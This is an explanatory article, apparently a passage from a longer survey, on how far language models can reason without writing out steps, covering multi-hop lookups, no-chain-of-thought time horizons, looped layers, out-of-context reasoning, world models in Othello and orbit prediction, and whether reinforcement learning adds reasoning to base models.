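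The drop at four hops is steeper than accumulated random errors would produce. If Gemini 3 Pro's 60 percent came from two hops that each succeeded independently 77 percent of the time, it should score 46 percent on three hops and 36 percent on four. It scored 34 percent on three and close to zero on four. Longer questions may also have involved harder facts, so this comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect such a drop if the network had too few layers to complete all the steps.

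Greenblatt's results on sums support the same conclusion. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86 percent. The two lookups can happen in parallel. When the models instead had to name the element whose atomic number was the total, accuracy fell to 36 and 7 percent, respectively. This task adds one easy lookup that has to wait for the sum. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

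The limit also depends on where the facts are. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops and got more than 75 percent right on four. So it can take four dependent steps when each one only requires finding a matching entry in the text, but retrieving the facts from its weights is much harder.

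Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that OpenRouter, the service Greenblatt used to reach it, didn't send back. That would make its scores too high.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Hops measure only one kind of difficulty, so researchers use time horizons to compare models across many kinds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR uses software tasks and lets the model work as an agent. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured time horizons for answers given without a chain of thought,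 on tasks such as maths problems, puzzles and science questions.

The method fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ],

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, *Think Fast* put *h* at 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Its median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

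OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran it on 37 sets of tasks from *Think Fast*, with instructions to give the answer as its first token. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, so the tests were too easy to show where it starts to fail. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fitted curve had *h* = 2.5 hours and *k* = 0.28. That curve gives Astra an 80 percent chance of solving a one-minute task and a 41 percent chance of solving one that takes a person ten hours, which is hard to believe.

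The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes and gave the published range of 8 minutes to an hour. They think 15 to 40 minutes is most likely, and note that Britain's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on maths alone. The lower end of the range is fairly solid, since leaving out the sets with no variation in Astra's scores still gives 9 minutes. The upper end depends on the assumed failures. With only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes and the range is 10 minutes to 5 hours.

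Even the low estimate is well above GPT-5.5's three minutes and has already passed the forecast for 2028. But the improvement was very uneven:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
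| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, but it solved fewer than a third of the sudokus. Filler still helped it on some tasks, with 500 extra tokens raising its score on competition maths by 12 points. A small amount of filler lowered its score on one strategy task by 14 points.

A horizon of half an hour measures how hard a task is for people, not how many steps the network takes. A person may spend most of that time on approaches that fail, or on arithmetic that a network does in a few layers.

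### A question with six links

Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions to find out how long a chain Astra could follow, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The most informative one asks for a chemical element. To answer it step by step, one has to find:

1. the city where Albert Einstein was born
2. the longest river that flows through the city
3. the national capital farthest downstream on the river
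4. the inventor whose name the capital's international airport bears
5. the number of letters in the inventor's surname
6. the element with that atomic number

Subramani withheld the answers to keep them out of training data. Shorter versions of the question supply one of the intermediate answers, so that the model can start further down the list:

| The question names | Links left | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
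|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The birthplace | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Only Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent is small enough to be chance, but the fall from 62 to 20 percent is not. The fact added at that point is Einstein's birthplace, which Astra could surely give if asked directly. The failures seem to come from having to do one more lookup before the other five.

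The 20 percent may overstate what Astra can do with six links. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that skipped the first five links and picked one of the seven corresponding elements at random would be right about 14 percent of the time. Four successes in 20 attempts is too close to that to rule out guessing. The 100 percent on three links and the scores on four and five links are far too high to come from such guesses.

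Some links don't lower accuracy. In another of Subramani's questions, Astra had to identify the crop used to make a drink and then find a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the crop. Astra's accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the question had two more links at the start, from a flag to its country and from the country to its national drink. These facts are so closely associated that the network may have gone from the flag to the drink in one step. The number of links in a question is therefore an upper limit on the number of hops the model took.

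Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. This is a reasonable impression rather than a measurement, because there were few questions and the repeated attempts all used the same wording. Subramani also estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra fails, which is much shorter than Astra's estimated time horizon.

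### Why did Astra improve so much?

Astra's design was in the news a few days before Subramani and others could test the model. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running text through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives Nanbeige4.2-3B as a simple open example. It sends every token through all 22 of its layers twice, which gives it 44 layers of computation without adding more weights.

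OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's calculation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looped layers, but notes that twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

Looping could explain why unwritten reasoning improved so much even if the depth has at most doubled. An ordinary network can't return to a fact stored in layers it has already passed. A looped network runs its early layers again, so it can use a result from the first round to look up a fact in the second. A network that runs 60 layers twice has about the same serial depth as one with 120 separate layers, but it has two chances to look up each stored fact. Subramani finds this explanation increasingly plausible. It also fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, whose small network became much better at new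 two-hop questions when it ran the same four layers twice.

Raschka describes a 2025 study that supports part of this. Looping hardly changed how much information a network could store, but it improved performance on multi-step maths problems without adding any weights.

The rival explanation is that Astra is a more capable model overall. Raschka credits most of its success to better training methods and data, and OpenAI has also attributed the improvement to general intelligence. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain the improvement, because something specific must let the model look up more facts in one pass. That is true, but better training could be what changed. A network that finds each fact in fewer layers, or more reliably, has more layers left for the next one. Open models have become deeper only slowly in recent years, according to Redwood Research, so most of their progress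 must have come from something else.

Astra's scores don't clearly favour either account. It improved on most tasks, including science questions that depend heavily on knowledge, as a generally better model would. Some of the largest gains were on tasks with many dependent steps, as we would expect from looping, but it barely improved on sudoku, which also needs many dependent steps.

A third possibility is contamination, meaning that Astra's training data included the test questions and answers and Astra remembered them. Subramani suspected this when the first high estimates of Astra's time horizon appeared, but largely dropped the idea after writing new questions and finding the same large lead over Sol. The new questions don't rule out contamination in the time-horizon estimate itself, which relies on public test sets, but they make it unlikely that memorised answers account for the whole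 jump.

A proper test would be to train two networks on the same data, with the same serial depth, and loop the layers in only one of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on Astra.

### What the results imply for base models

Post-training changes a network's weights but not its layer structure. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines depth so that ordinary post-training doesn't affect it. By this definition, Astra's base model has room for as many steps as Astra if it loops the same number of times. Astra's perfect score on three links shows that the network can follow such a chain in one pass with some setting of its weights. We can't tell from that score whether pretraining had already produced such weights.

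Some evidence suggests that much of the ability to take unwritten steps comes from pretraining. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, and DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could often recall a name and pick out its last letter without any training in long reasoning. Brauer and colleagues also mention a study in which pause tokens helped networks that had seen them in pretraining, but gave mixed results when added only in fine-tuning. The developers of both models have also released the base versions, so researchers could run the same tests on them.

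On the other hand, developers now post-train models on huge numbers of maths problems and puzzles, which may strengthen the pathways these tests need. The direct evidence from base models is much weaker than the results for Gemini 3 Pro or Astra. Allen-Zhu presumes that three hops would need even larger training runs than two.

Failures of post-trained models are also imperfect evidence about base models. If Gemini 3 Pro can't follow four hops, its base model probably can't either. But post-training may sometimes make immediate answers worse, since it teaches models to write out their reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on Greenblatt's two-hop questions than the older Opus 4, although nobody has shown that post-training was the cause.

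All of these questions also specify which facts to look up and in what order. When a base model continues an email or a story, the text doesn't list these steps, and the network would have to find the relevant facts among everything it has stored. A model that can follow six links given in a question might not follow even three if it had to choose them itself.

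## Can training lead a model to a conclusion that no document states?

When Astra answers a question with three links, it has to combine the facts while it processes the question. A model might also reach a conclusion much earlier, while training is changing its weights. Suppose thousands of documents each contain one small clue about a city that none of them identifies. After training on them, a model may be able to name the city.

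Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for both cases. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) applies it whenever a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or in the text the model writes. This includes a model that gives two-hop answers without written steps, and one that trains on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and can then write the function's definition. Evans suggests that some of the reasoning behind such a definition could happen during training, as the network finds a compact way to fit the data.

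When someone asks a question, the model may use the forward pass to combine premises stored in its weights, or it may recall a conclusion that training has already stored there. The answer looks the same in both cases. It also looks the same if the model memorised it from a document, so most experiments on this question use invented names.

### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, studied whether a model could pass a test after reading about it without seeing an example. They invented seven chatbots that respond in different ways. Pangolin replies in German, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of the chatbots, then gave it a chatbot's name and a question such as "What's the weather like today?" For Pangolin,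 any reply in German counted as correct.

After training on 300 copies of each description, average accuracy was at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17 percent. Adding example conversations with three other chatbots made no difference without the paraphrases. When the training data included both, larger models did better than smaller ones.

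A network can predict 300 copies of a sentence by memorising the string. Representing what the sentence is about becomes more useful when the wording varies, which may be why the paraphrases helped. Even with paraphrases, the smallest GPT-3 models learned to recite the descriptions in response to new prompts but were much worse at behaving as the descriptions said.

In a harder version, some documents said that a company called Latent AI had made the chatbot Pangolin, others said that Pangolin replies in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The LLaMA-1 base model with 13 billion weights had the best average score, 9 percent. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions. Since the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, they must have drawn on both kinds of document, at least for this one task.

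Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the GPT-3 base model could learn to favor the more reliable of two invented news sources. TechNews and BusinessNews gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one of the two. When these descriptions matched TechNews three-quarters of the time, the model gave TechNews's version for 92 percent of the remaining chatbots. When they matched each source equally often, it did so for 60 percent. No document stated that TechNews was more reliable, so this preference came from a pattern across many documents.

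### Naming a city from distances

The best-known example of a conclusion formed in training comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, on statements such as "The geodesic distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". City 50337 was a code for Paris, and four other codes stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each code, 5,045 training examples gave the city's distance or compass direction from a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't just work out the location from a nearby city.

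Three distances are usually enough to find a place on a map. The distance from Sydney puts it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance settles which point is right. But each training example contained only one distance.

After training the models, the researchers asked them questions about City 50337 without giving any distances or letting them write out their reasoning. On average, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time. A model that knew the five real cities but not which code belonged to which would score 20 percent. The models also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

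Treutlein and colleagues don't think the fine-tuned models could have recalled the distances and worked out the location only when asked, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed when they put up to 200 training examples in its prompt instead. If it couldn't find the city with the distances in its prompt, it probably couldn't do so by recalling them. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had already linked the code to Paris during training. The argument isn't conclusive, because examples stored in weights may behave differently from examples in a prompt.

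They tried four other tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with code names, such as *x* + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that both multiplied and added |
| Coins | Single flips of coins with different biases | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities usually distinguished a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 |
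| Hidden bits | Whether sums of several unknown 0s and 1s were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80 percent, where guessing gives 50 |
| Unnamed functions | Outputs from either of two functions, with no code names | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The coin task shows that training can combine evidence from many examples. Telling the two biases apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each example contained only one. The researchers used the probabilities the models gave to correctly identify which coin each had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The poor results on unnamed functions suggest that a code name helps, perhaps because the network can attach the conclusion to it.

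GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. They got similar results for the hidden bits with a Llama 3 model, but did not specifically test base models. Since the fine-tuning used the ordinary next-token loss, pretraining could in principle have the same effect. But web text rarely contains 5,045 clues in the same format about one unknown name, and it mixes any clues with vast amounts of unrelated material. The researchers think this could make such conclusions harder to reach, although the greater variety might also help.

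### What the fine-tuning changed

GPT-3.5 could already produce many facts about Paris before it was trained on the code, probably including its rough distance from Sydney. Training could therefore improve the model's predictions either by storing thousands of separate distances or by making the model treat City 50337 like Paris, which would improve all of those predictions at once.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a change of the simpler kind in Gemma 3 12B, apparently the post-trained version. They used the city and function tasks, and a task in which a model learns to always pick the safer (or riskier) of two options and then describes itself accordingly. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on at one layer. Then they recorded what it added to the network's activations at 20 tokens of a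 training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

The additions all pointed along nearly the same line, even in the unrelated passage. The add-on was therefore doing little more than this:

h′ = h + c · v

Here *h* is the list of activations for a token, *v* is a fixed list of numbers of the same length, and *c* is a number that scales *v*. Researchers call *v* a steering vector. When Wang and colleagues trained only a steering vector, it did at least as well as the add-on in all three tasks. In the city and function tasks, they applied it only at the code name.

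They suggest that the model already represents ideas such as caution, or a particular city, and that many parts of the network use these representations. Fine-tuning finds a vector that activates the right one, which lets the model answer questions that the training never covered. When they converted one vector from the safe-choice task into tokens, the top results included "cautious" and "lowering". This account also makes the food questions look less impressive, because if the code already acts like Paris, choosing French food takes no more steps than it would for Paris itself.

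The account is plausible, but some details don't fit neatly. The obvious way to make "City 12345" act like London is to add the difference between the activations for "London" and those for the code. This worked in early layers, but the trained vectors looked almost nothing like that difference, and training again from a different random start produced a different vector. Evidently many vectors work, and it is unclear what they have in common. Add-ons at every layer produced hardly any correct answers on the city and function tasks, so Gemma's success with one layer may be a poor guide to what happened inside GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public.

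In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new words to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, apparently the base versions, and trained only the lists of numbers that stand for those words. The training questions were about which of two words was "smaller", whether two were equal, or whether one was a subset of the other.

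When the training data contained only the minimum needed to deduce the answers, such as A < B and B < C, both models averaged 45 percent on new yes-or-no questions. With a richer set of examples, they reached 65 and 60 percent. On the "smaller than" questions, both models did better when the words were further apart in the order. If they were reasoning along the chain, we would expect them to do worse, because getting from A to F takes more steps than getting from A to C. Training may instead have placed the words along a scale, as if they were numbers, where distant positions are easier to tell apart.

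### Conclusions that training misses

Training often fails to produce a conclusion that follows easily from the data. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, taught models about people with invented names such as ReverentDawn. Some facts gave a person's birth year and others said that two people were born in the same year. These are the results for the post-trained LLaMA-2 13B, in percent:

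| Facts taught | Question | Guessing | Trained separately | Trained side by side | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years of two people | Were they born in the same year? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| One birth year, and who shares it | When was the other person born? | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| A shares a birth year with B and with C | Do B and C share one? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

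The models had learned the individual facts, since the researchers trained them until they answered over 90 percent of questions about those facts correctly. Pythia 12B, a base model, gave similar results, so post-training isn't the cause. The failure resembles what Balesni and colleagues found with Russ's spouse. Here, though, putting the related facts next to each other in the training text made almost no difference.

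Ten thousand worked examples of the same kind of inference raised the scores only slightly. Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the facts it needed before answering. Accuracy rose to 93.5 percent on the task of comparing two birth years, but stayed near chance on the other two tasks because the model never retrieved the person with the same birth year. The researchers link this failure to the reversal curse.

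Training probably led to the conclusion that City 50337 is Paris, but not to ReverentDawn's birth year, because the first was much more useful for prediction. Treating City 50337 as Paris made thousands of training examples easier to predict. Storing the unstated birth year would hardly have helped, because the network could memorise "ReverentDawn was born in the same year as" and the name that follows. If this is right, training tends to produce an unstated conclusion when that conclusion helps predict the text. We shouldn't assume that a base model has drawn every conclusion its documents support. For example, its training data might include the date of a burglary and, elsewhere, a record showing that the suspect was abroad that day, without training ever connecting the two.

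### Is "inferred" the wrong word?

A model that gains only a single vector has still inferred something in the statistical sense of the word, since even fitting a straight line to measurements counts as inference. Here the 5,045 examples were the data, the city's identity was the unknown, and the model's estimate was usually right.

The objection is stronger if "infer" means reasoning. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors, which can lead it to the right city without any reasoning about the candidates. Nothing in the evidence suggests the model listed Madrid, Brussels and Paris and compared each with the distances.

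People learn in a similar way, however. A reader of a long novel may gradually come to think that an invented nickname means Paris, without being able to say which scene convinced her. Most of us would be happy to say that she had figured it out. It seems acceptable to say the same of the model, as long as we make clear that training produced the link and that the evidence doesn't point to a chain of reasoning.

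The vector explanation also suggests that training can activate an idea only if the network already has it. GPT-3.5 did learn to define functions such as *x* + 883, for which it probably had no ready-made representation, but it already knew how to add. To test whether learning to predict can produce something new, researchers have trained networks that start with no knowledge.

### From Othello moves to the board

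In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on where all the discs are and what colour they are, which a written list of moves does not show.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 20 million Othello games, each a list of random legal moves. It learned only to predict the next move, which makes it a kind of base model for Othello. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the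 four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26.2 percent when the network had random weights. Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent, largely because of how the squares were labelled. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, describe later work in which linear probes had an error rate below 10 percent when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This labelling suits a network that predicts both players' moves in turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that it works even for a network with a single layer.

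Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by changing its activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, so memory of similar positions can hardly explain the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this work as evidence that a language model can keep track of a changing situation.

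Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that such a network has learned the board in a form it can use for other tasks. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples. Players can often reach the same board with the same moves in a different order. If the network generalizes from the board, it should predict the same label for both orders.

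A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An identical network without that training scored 0.71. The Othello network was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because the next-token loss rewards predicting legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also mention a 2024 analysis that found separate rules of thumb inside an Othello network rather than a single coherent model of the game.

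These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A collection of rules of thumb can still produce an accurate representation of the board, and a network can use that representation to choose moves without relying on it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues also report a more favorable result from fine-tuning transformers to judge which player had more discs. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the one without that training. Learning to predict moves had clearly taught it something useful about the board.

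### From orbits to gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million weights was trained only to predict the next token in records of ten million simulated solar systems. Each record gave the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values to turn it into a token. The model's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

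Next, they fine-tuned the network to give the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, using 1 percent of the true values as examples. If it had been relying on Newton's law all along, a few examples should have been enough, but its forces were poor. They repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. Newton's law is

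F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

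A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network may have had no way to learn it from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to account for the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This time the formula was *m₁*/*eʳ*, in which the force does weaken with distance, but not at the right rate.

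Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on the tokens. The network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each of the 7,000 values, so it has to learn from scratch that neighbouring values are close in space. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the coordinates back from its token representations, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

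They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to the past positions so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Linear probes gave these approximate R² values:

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it calculated the force. That is less surprising than it sounds, because for short time steps the next position is roughly

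next = 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration.

A network that sees only the last two positions has to calculate something close to the acceleration to predict the next one accurately, and for a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is proportional to force. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass the same in every system, so their networks never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. They show that a transformer can represent the force under the right conditions, but they didn't repeat the test of whether it applies Newton's law to a new task.

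The networks that saw 100 positions also made more accurate predictions than those that saw two. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's method over Kepler's in these networks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa stresses that the study tested whether models have made this leap so far, not whether they could.

A base model trained on web text, by contrast, was trained on thousands of documents that state Newton's law, so it can recite the law without inferring anything from orbits. Recognising where the law applies is harder. Vafa and colleagues gave three post-trained reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor, although models like these can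 easily state the law of gravity. This was a small test of models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

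## Does a base model reason when it writes the steps out?

The limit of a few hops applies only when a network has to answer at once. If it writes a chain of thought first, as in the example of 347 × 28, it can spread the work over many passes.

A school maths problem shows the difference. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, gave the base model Llama 2 70B a question about 39 girls and 4 boys who try out for a basketball team. The coach calls 26 of them back, and the question is how many didn't make the cut. The model began "Answer: 21 students didn't", which is wrong. To get the first digit right, it had to combine all three numbers in one pass. When a few words from another model led it to work in steps, it reached the correct answer, 17. Written steps divide up the work like this:

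| Text so far | What the next pass has to work out |
|---|---|
| Answer: | 39 + 4 − 26 |
| 39 + 4 = | 39 + 4 |
| 39 + 4 = 43, and 43 − 26 = | 43 − 26 |

When the model writes "43", the result goes from the top of the network back to the bottom, where every layer can use it. A twenty-step problem therefore needs no more layers than a two-step one, as long as the model gets each step right. But a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a ten-step solution without error only 35 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, the figure is 74 percent.

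### Facts that rarely appear together

Written steps can also help with questions that need very little depth. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries seldom describe the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "The capital of France is Paris" splits a question that its training text seldom covers directly into two that the text does cover.

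The same is true of probabilities. Suppose that some documents report rainfall and river levels, others report river levels and road closures, and none report rainfall and closures together. After heavy rain, the river is high 90 percent of the time. The road closes on 90 percent of days when the river is high and 10 percent of days when it isn't. If rain affects the road only through the river, then

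P(closed | rain) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

No document would teach a model this number directly, but the model could write down a river level, predict the state of the road from it, and average the predictions from several such attempts. Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of variables. When training covers only neighbouring pairs, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate for variables further apart than predicting directly.

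Researchers trained small base models from scratch on records drawn from a set of 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. Each record covered a cluster of closely related variables, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models were much better at predicting one variable in such a pair from the other if they wrote down other variables first. They did about as well when they chose these variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

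Writing down irrelevant variables didn't help, so the extra forward passes alone can't explain the improvement. Writing out the steps also made little difference when each record contained nearly all the variables. Human writing is much messier than these records, but it is similarly local, since most documents cover a few closely related topics.

### Nudging a base model into steps

A base model that can use written steps may still not write any, because in many documents the word "Answer:" comes just before a bare number. Fei and colleagues tested how little help it needs. They let Llama 2 70B write until its most likely next token had a probability below 40 percent. At that point Llama 2 7B Chat, a post-trained model a tenth of its size, supplied one word, and the base model continued from there. They did the same with Google's Gemma 2 models, using a threshold of 30 percent. These are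 the scores on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems:

| | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Small post-trained model alone | 25.5% | 63.8% |
| Large base model, nudged by the small one | 46.2% | 74.6% |
| Large post-trained model | 48.5% | 85.4% |

The small model produced only about 10 percent of the text on most tests, and about 5 percent for Gemma 2. The nudged Llama 2 averaged 57.9 percent across eleven benchmarks, slightly above the large post-trained model's 56.7 percent.

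In one GSM8K problem, Jen pays $400 for travel supplies, and her tickets cost 50 percent more than the supplies. The question is "How much does travel cost?" and the expected answer is $1,000. On its own, Llama 2 70B calculated $600 for the tickets and $1,000 in total, then subtracted the supplies and answered $600, which is reasonable because the question is ambiguous. With nudging, it gave the expected answer. The small model added words such as "To", "Here are", "Step" and "So", and wrote the closing line, but the base model had already calculated both amounts. In this case nudging changed how the model organised its answer more than its ability to calculate.

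The base model is also more capable than its 10 percent score suggests. Llama 2 70B scored 47.3 percent on GSM8K when Fei and colleagues put three sample exchanges in the prompt instead of nudging it. Much of the low score came from giving the model a bare question. Across the benchmarks, though, nudging did better on average than the sample exchanges.

The method worked less well with Llama 3. The 70-billion-weight base model scored 39.7 percent and the 8-billion-weight post-trained model 73.3 percent, but the two together scored only 68.5 percent. Fei and colleagues point out that Meta designed Llama 3's post-training to strengthen skills such as maths. The nudging results are good evidence that Llama 2 70B already had most of the skill it needed, but post-training can add more than a habit of working in steps.

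### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning or bring it out?

Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. In 2025, researchers began to debate whether this teaches a model new reasoning or only makes the base model's better solutions more common.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions over many attempts. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

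1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256.

On six sets of maths problems, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. The base models, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. They also tested programming and visual problems, but most of those comparisons started from models that were already post-trained.

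A correct answer can be a lucky guess, so they read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one valid derivation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that guessing matters more than this suggests. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could easily guess one correctly in 1,024 attempts. They had another language model judge the reasoning, and counted a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. The judge was a fairly small model, though they checked its reliability by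 hand.

Rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's derivations are valid, and that valid ones reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and invalid ones 10 percent. The average success rate is then 26 percent. Training makes valid derivations more common because they are rewarded far more often than average.

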